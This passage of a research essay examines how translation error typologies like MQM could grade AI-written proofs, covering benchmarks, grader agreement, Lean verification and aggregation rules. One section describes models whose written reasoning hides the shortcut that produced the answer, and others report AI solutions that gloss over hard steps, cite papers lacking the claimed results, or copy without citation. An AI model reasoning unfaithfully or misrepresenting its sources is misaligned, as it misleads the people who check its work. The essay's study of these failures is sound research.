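The researchers used the free descriptions to check whether the typology covered what people noticed. Someone could also count how many more failures the annotators reported once they had the list. But the list always came second, and translators who reviewed their own marks found many more errors without any new instructions. The annotators also knew that every run had failed, so they had a reason to search for faults. Half the annotators would have to examine the run again without the list to separate the effect of the typology from that of a second look.

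The same study includes a check that would be useful for any typology of reasoning errors. The researchers also looked for errors in 500 debates that had reached the correct answer, using instructions that concealed the outcome, and compared them with the errors in failed debates. A type of error that is equally common in both may be a flaw in the reasoning, but it probably didn't cause the failures.

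A direct test could use a mix of correct proofs and proofs with known flaws. Experts would be randomly assigned to give each proof an overall score, to mark its errors, or to mark and classify them. Separate groups are better than having everyone use all three methods, because an expert who has learned the categories can't forget them when giving an overall score.

Suppose that experts accept 15% of the flawed proofs when they give only an overall score and 8% when they classify errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of flawed proofs needed for each method is:

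n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.15 − 0.08)² ≈ 322

This estimate treats the judgements as independent, so a real study would need somewhat more of them. It would also need correct proofs to measure false alarms. TRAIL's annotators took 30 to 40 minutes and received $12.66 per trace. At those rates, the 644 judgements needed to compare two methods on flawed proofs would take about 320 to 430 hours and cost around $8,200, though Olympiad medallists would probably charge more.

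## Where reasoning differs from translation

Even if experts are more careful when they mark individual errors, someone still has to turn the marks into a grade. MQM does this by adding up penalties, which can rank an invalid proof above a valid one.

### One false step can void a proof

Suppose two models try to prove the same theorem. The first proof rests on a false lemma, so it is invalid. Under Google's weights, the grader marks one major error, for a penalty of 5. The second proof is valid but has six small slips in different steps, such as a missing bracket or a misnumbered equation. At 1 point each, they add up to a penalty of 6. Lower is better, so the invalid proof gets the better score.

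A heavier penalty for major errors doesn't solve the problem. If it were 10 points, the invalid proof would still score better than a valid one with 11 minor errors. Averaging over segments, as MQM does for translations, makes the problem worse, because correct steps dilute the penalty for the fatal one. A 5-point penalty for the false lemma averages 1 point per step in a proof of five steps and 0.1 in a proof of 50.

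Adding up penalties suits translation because one mistranslated sentence usually doesn't make the others less useful. In mathematics, one error can undermine whatever depends on it, even in other documents. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts written by one of its models because of a single wrong sign. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the error invalidated a central argument and a construction that two derivative manuscripts relied on.

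Google's version of MQM has one mark that overrides the sum of the other errors, 25 points for a non-translation, and a grader could treat a proof with a fatal error the same way. Olympiad graders already do something similar. A rubric in the study by Ospanov and colleagues gives 6 of 7 points to a sound argument with minor errors and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. Graders using it also ignore failed attempts that the solution later abandons, since nothing depends on them. Under the rubric in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), steps that depend on a false central claim earn nothing, but valid results that don't depend on it keep their points.

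### Labelling the first error

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to identify only the earliest wrong step, which avoided having to add up errors. If a solution finds x = 2 where x should be 3, its next steps may apply algebra correctly to the wrong number, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether those steps are right.

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an exam. Three of them labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth annotator and, if needed, a fifth, until three gave the same answer. The table covers the 3,400 solutions on which three annotators agreed.

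| Problem set | First three agreed, flawed solutions | First three agreed, sound solutions | Correct answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Agreement was lowest on the hardest problems, where solutions with correct answers also contained the most errors. True agreement was even lower than reported, because Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three of five annotators agreed. The annotators also had an advantage over translators, because a language model had already divided the solutions into steps of similar size, so they could not disagree about where an error began or ended.

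Zheng and colleagues didn't ask for error types because they considered sorting the errors into categories intractable. Researchers still use their first-error task, for example in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). But its label leaves out everything after the first error, including any later, unrelated mistake.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions to recent competition problems. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake or builds on one, and one wrong step fails the solution. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions, so an average over steps would have made it look much better than it was. The number of wrong steps also depends partly on how early the first mistake occurs. If every step relies on the one before, a mistake in the second of ten steps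 makes nine steps wrong, while the same mistake in the ninth makes only two wrong.

Law exams may call for the opposite rule. *SoK* (2026), a study of how to grade legal answers, proposes judging follow-on errors against the student's earlier decision. A student who chooses the wrong rule but applies it correctly would then lose marks only for the choice. This is a fair way to measure a student's skill, but it wouldn't help a mathematician decide whether to trust a theorem.

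Recording which steps depend on which would serve both purposes. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites a proof as separate modules, each with its own premises and conclusion. The model then checks each module, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. In one example, a lemma shows that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this to conclude that all the set's nonzero members have the same sign, which doesn't follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2. The checker rejects only the later lemma, and anyone can trace which conclusions depend on it.

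Someone still has to decide which errors are fatal, and the decision matters more than in translation. Under MQM, a wrong severity rating usually changes the score by 4 points, but when grading reasoning it can reverse the verdict. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on unpublished research problems. It told referees to treat an error as minor if they were confident enough in a specialist's ability to fix it that the correction would not need review.

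The standard for judging a missing argument can also vary. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses two grading policies. For Olympiad solutions, a missing argument is a substantial error unless a competent reader could easily supply it. For expert-level mathematics, it is minor if the solution states the claim it needs and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason why the route fails. A solution that only sketches a hard lemma could therefore fail under the first policy and pass under the second.

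### Grading without a source text

A translator can compare each phrase with the source, but a grader of a proof often has to work out whether a step is true. ProcessBench's annotators only had to find errors, but they hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Pandit and colleagues also gave their annotators the official solutions.

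This help wasn't always enough. In a few cases (under 1%), ProcessBench's annotators agreed that every step was right although the final answer didn't match the reference. Either they had all missed an error or the reference was wrong. Expert-written problems do contain mistakes. According to the reference list of *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the 350 problems in FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test. Epoch revised 135 problems and removed 12.

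A correct reference can mislead graders too. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared models' proofs with human ones. It rejected three because they left out a case that the longer human proof covered, though the statement didn't require that case and two experts ruled the proofs correct. WMT's crowd workers may have made the same kind of mistake when they ranked the Chinese–English Human-B last.

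A grader can often reject a step without knowing whether the theorem is true, but only if the step is written out. Abouzaid and colleagues report that AI systems often handled the routine parts of a solution in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments", which leaves the grader to supply the proof. Others cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result, which a grader can discover only by reading the papers.

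### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if the answer depends on it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the written steps. For example, a misleading hint may change a model's answer even though its reasoning never mentions the hint.

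Checking that the steps are right doesn't tell a grader whether the model used them to reach its answer. As *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out, a consistent chain of steps could be genuine reasoning or an explanation after the fact. To tell them apart, researchers can change a step and see whether the answer changes too. Suppose a model works out (3 + 4) × 2 by writing "7 × 2" and then "14". If researchers change "7 × 2" to "8 × 2" and the model then answers 16, it is using that step, but if it still answers 14, it is ignoring it.

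The evidence on how often models do this is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it, or kept writing long after settling on an answer. It also cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be faithful when a model cannot do the task without it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than models without that training, though the researchers tested only one kind of hint on one set of exam questions.

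A valid proof is valid however the model found it, so faithfulness matters less for grading proofs than it might seem. MQM annotators likewise judge a translation without asking how the translator arrived at it. Faithfulness becomes important when someone uses the error types to explain or correct a model's behaviour. For example, a developer who sees many errors labelled "unwarranted assumption" might train the model to justify its assumptions. If the errors came from a shortcut that the written proof doesn't show, the model might learn to write better justifications while still taking the shortcut.

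### Too few qualified graders

WMT has had trouble finding annotators for some languages, and research mathematics has far fewer potential graders. Abouzaid and colleagues recruited 30 expert referees for 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each. The referees met at Harvard for two days, and two or three of them graded each solution. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Grading them at the same ratio would require about 555 referees, although referees could reuse some of their work on manuscripts with related results.

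Few people can judge even a small part of the collection. Infobae reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found only seven relevant. Infobae's late-November article, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), quotes another mathematician, Roland Bauerschmidt, who called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. The company says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's November article credits experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

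Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. This check is an alternative to human error marking, because a proof with a fatal gap won't pass, however well it reads. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worried about serious errors among the rest.

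Lean checks only the statement in the code, so an expert still has to decide whether that statement matches the theorem the paper claims to prove. Barkallah and colleagues add that formal libraries don't yet cover much of modern mathematics, and that experts can need months or years to formalise a research result, even with AI. By contrast, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its model spent 88 hours on a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying it took only another 17 hours. If other results go as quickly, experts could spend less time checking steps and more time checking statements. But a missing Lean proof doesn't show that an argument is wrong, and most legal or medical reasoning can't be written in Lean.

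Language models could also grade, but weak ones tend to approve almost everything. On Hard2Verify's steps, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect steps) of 86.5%, while Llama 3.3 70B had 54.3%, barely better than guessing. Three leading models were more accurate at judging their own steps than at producing them, which makes Pandit and colleagues hopeful that a grader needn't be as capable as the system it grades. But this is a low bar, because a model that gets 60% of its steps right can judge 60% of them correctly by approving them all. It then has to catch only a few errors, without many false alarms, to do better at checking than at solving.

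Another way to protect graders is to penalize bad proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes the third batch of First Proof problems, released on 14 October 2026, in which a wrong solution could score below zero while a blank one scored zero. Under this rule, a system that can't solve a problem does better by leaving it blank.

### Error lists go out of date

The instructions for ProcessBench, released in 2024, described four typical kinds of error: mathematical, logical, conceptual, and missing conditions or justifications. Less than two years later, Abouzaid and colleagues described faults that don't all fit these categories. A glossed-over step is a missing justification, but citing a real paper that doesn't contain the claimed result is harder to classify. Several solutions to one problem also followed an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it, in places line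 by line, and even reused its labels. Copying without citation is a serious fault in a research paper, but it isn't an error of reasoning.

Google's translation typology has a catch-all category for errors that fit no other category, and the researchers extended the list after their pilot. Graders of reasoning could also add categories whenever too many errors end up under "other".

Revising the list of error categories makes it harder to compare results over time. *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining First Proof's second and third batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring had changed. If graders describe each error in their own words as well as choosing a category, someone can later sort the old errors into the new categories without rereading every proof. Regrading a sample of old solutions with the new list would show how much of a change in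 the error counts comes from the list itself.

Dropping the categories wouldn't fully solve the problem, because collections of marked errors also become outdated. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to check reasoning steps, scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first error in ProcessBench. It scored 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify, which has harder problems and solutions by stronger models.

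### Adapting MQM to proofs

Graders can keep MQM's practice of marking where each error is and how serious it is. They should also note which later steps depend on the error, and base severity on whether a simple repair would make the argument work. Instead of adding up penalties, they can then fail a proof if its conclusion depends on a fatal error. They can count small slips separately and use them only to rank the proofs that pass. Under this rule, the proof with the false lemma fails and the one with six slips passes.

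Independent repeat ratings are still useful, but averaging them isn't. If one of three graders finds a real fatal gap, the proof is invalid whatever the other two thought. Suppose each grader catches 70% of fatal gaps and wrongly reports a gap in 10% of valid proofs, and their mistakes are independent. Then at least one of the three will catch about 97% of fatal gaps, but at least one will also wrongly report a gap in about 27% of valid proofs.

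| The proof fails if | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three graders report a fatal gap | 78% | 3% |
| At least one of three graders reports a fatal gap | 97% | 27% |

Barkallah and colleagues use the stricter rule with automatic checkers, accepting a proof only if it passes every run. Human graders can do better by treating a single report as a reason to look again. The other two graders can check the reported step and say whether they now see the gap. This should remove many of the false alarms, but it can't catch a gap that all three missed, and real graders probably overlook the same subtle errors more often than is assumed in the table.
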